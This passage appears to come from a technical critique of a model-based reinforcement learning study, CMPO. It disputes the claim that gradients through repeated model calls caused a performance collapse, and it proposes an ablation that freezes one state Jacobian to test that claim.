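Planning helped on the three tasks where the policy had more room to improve. Clavera and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with MAAC. Planning raised its average return on the ant from 3,060 to 3,970, although the ant results varied widely, and it made little difference on the half-cheetah.

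Song and colleagues attribute the drop from 954 to 22 to backpropagation through repeated model calls, but H = 3 involves very little repetition. The first action reaches the critic through z₁ and z₂, so the gradient contains only one state-to-state Jacobian, ∂z₂/∂z₁. The block policy does not use z₁, so it adds nothing to that matrix. For the gradient to grow a thousandfold, this one Jacobian would have to stretch some direction by a factor of about 1,000. A stiff contact might produce such a derivative, but that would be a single very large factor, whereas long rollouts fail because growth accumulates over many steps.

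CMPO's results at other horizons also count against this explanation. It performed best at H = 2 and H = 4. At H = 2, the objective is R(z₀, a₀) + γQ(z₁, a₁), whose gradient contains no state-to-state Jacobian even with a step-by-step model, so removing a product of Jacobians cannot explain why CMPO works so well at that horizon. At H = 5, performance declined although the model still needed only one call. Song and colleagues attribute the decline to prediction error, which also grew with the horizon in the block models, though more slowly than in step-by-step rollouts.

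Other methods differentiate through similar or much longer rollouts without collapsing. PWM differentiates through 16 steps of a TD-MPC2 model, even with 152 action dimensions. Its models were trained in advance, whereas CMPO learns its model from scratch, so CMPO's derivatives may be much worse early in training. But Amos and colleagues also learned their model from scratch, and they trained a policy for a simulated humanoid by differentiating through two model steps.

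The MAAC comparison needs similar caution because Song and colleagues built that baseline themselves by adding MAAC's policy update to TD-MPC2. Keeping the rest of the agent the same makes the comparison more controlled, but it leaves out parts of the original method, such as its ensemble of probabilistic models. The original method had benefited from backpropagating through its model. The new version's oscillating gradient norm shows that its updates varied in size, but not that a product of Jacobians caused the variation or that CMPO's steadier gradients pointed in a better direction.

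Wrong derivatives in the step-by-step model are a more plausible cause of the collapse, since even one inaccurate Jacobian can push the policy towards actions that score well only inside the model. Settings that suit the block model, such as the learning rate or the weight of the randomness bonus, may also work badly for the step-by-step model. To narrow down the cause, one could keep the step-by-step model but treat z₁ as a constant when computing the derivative of z₂, which removes the only state-to-state Jacobian and changes nothing else. If the walking score recovered, that Jacobian would be the cause, either because it was too large or because it was wrong. If the score stayed near 22, the cause would have to be elsewhere in the agent.
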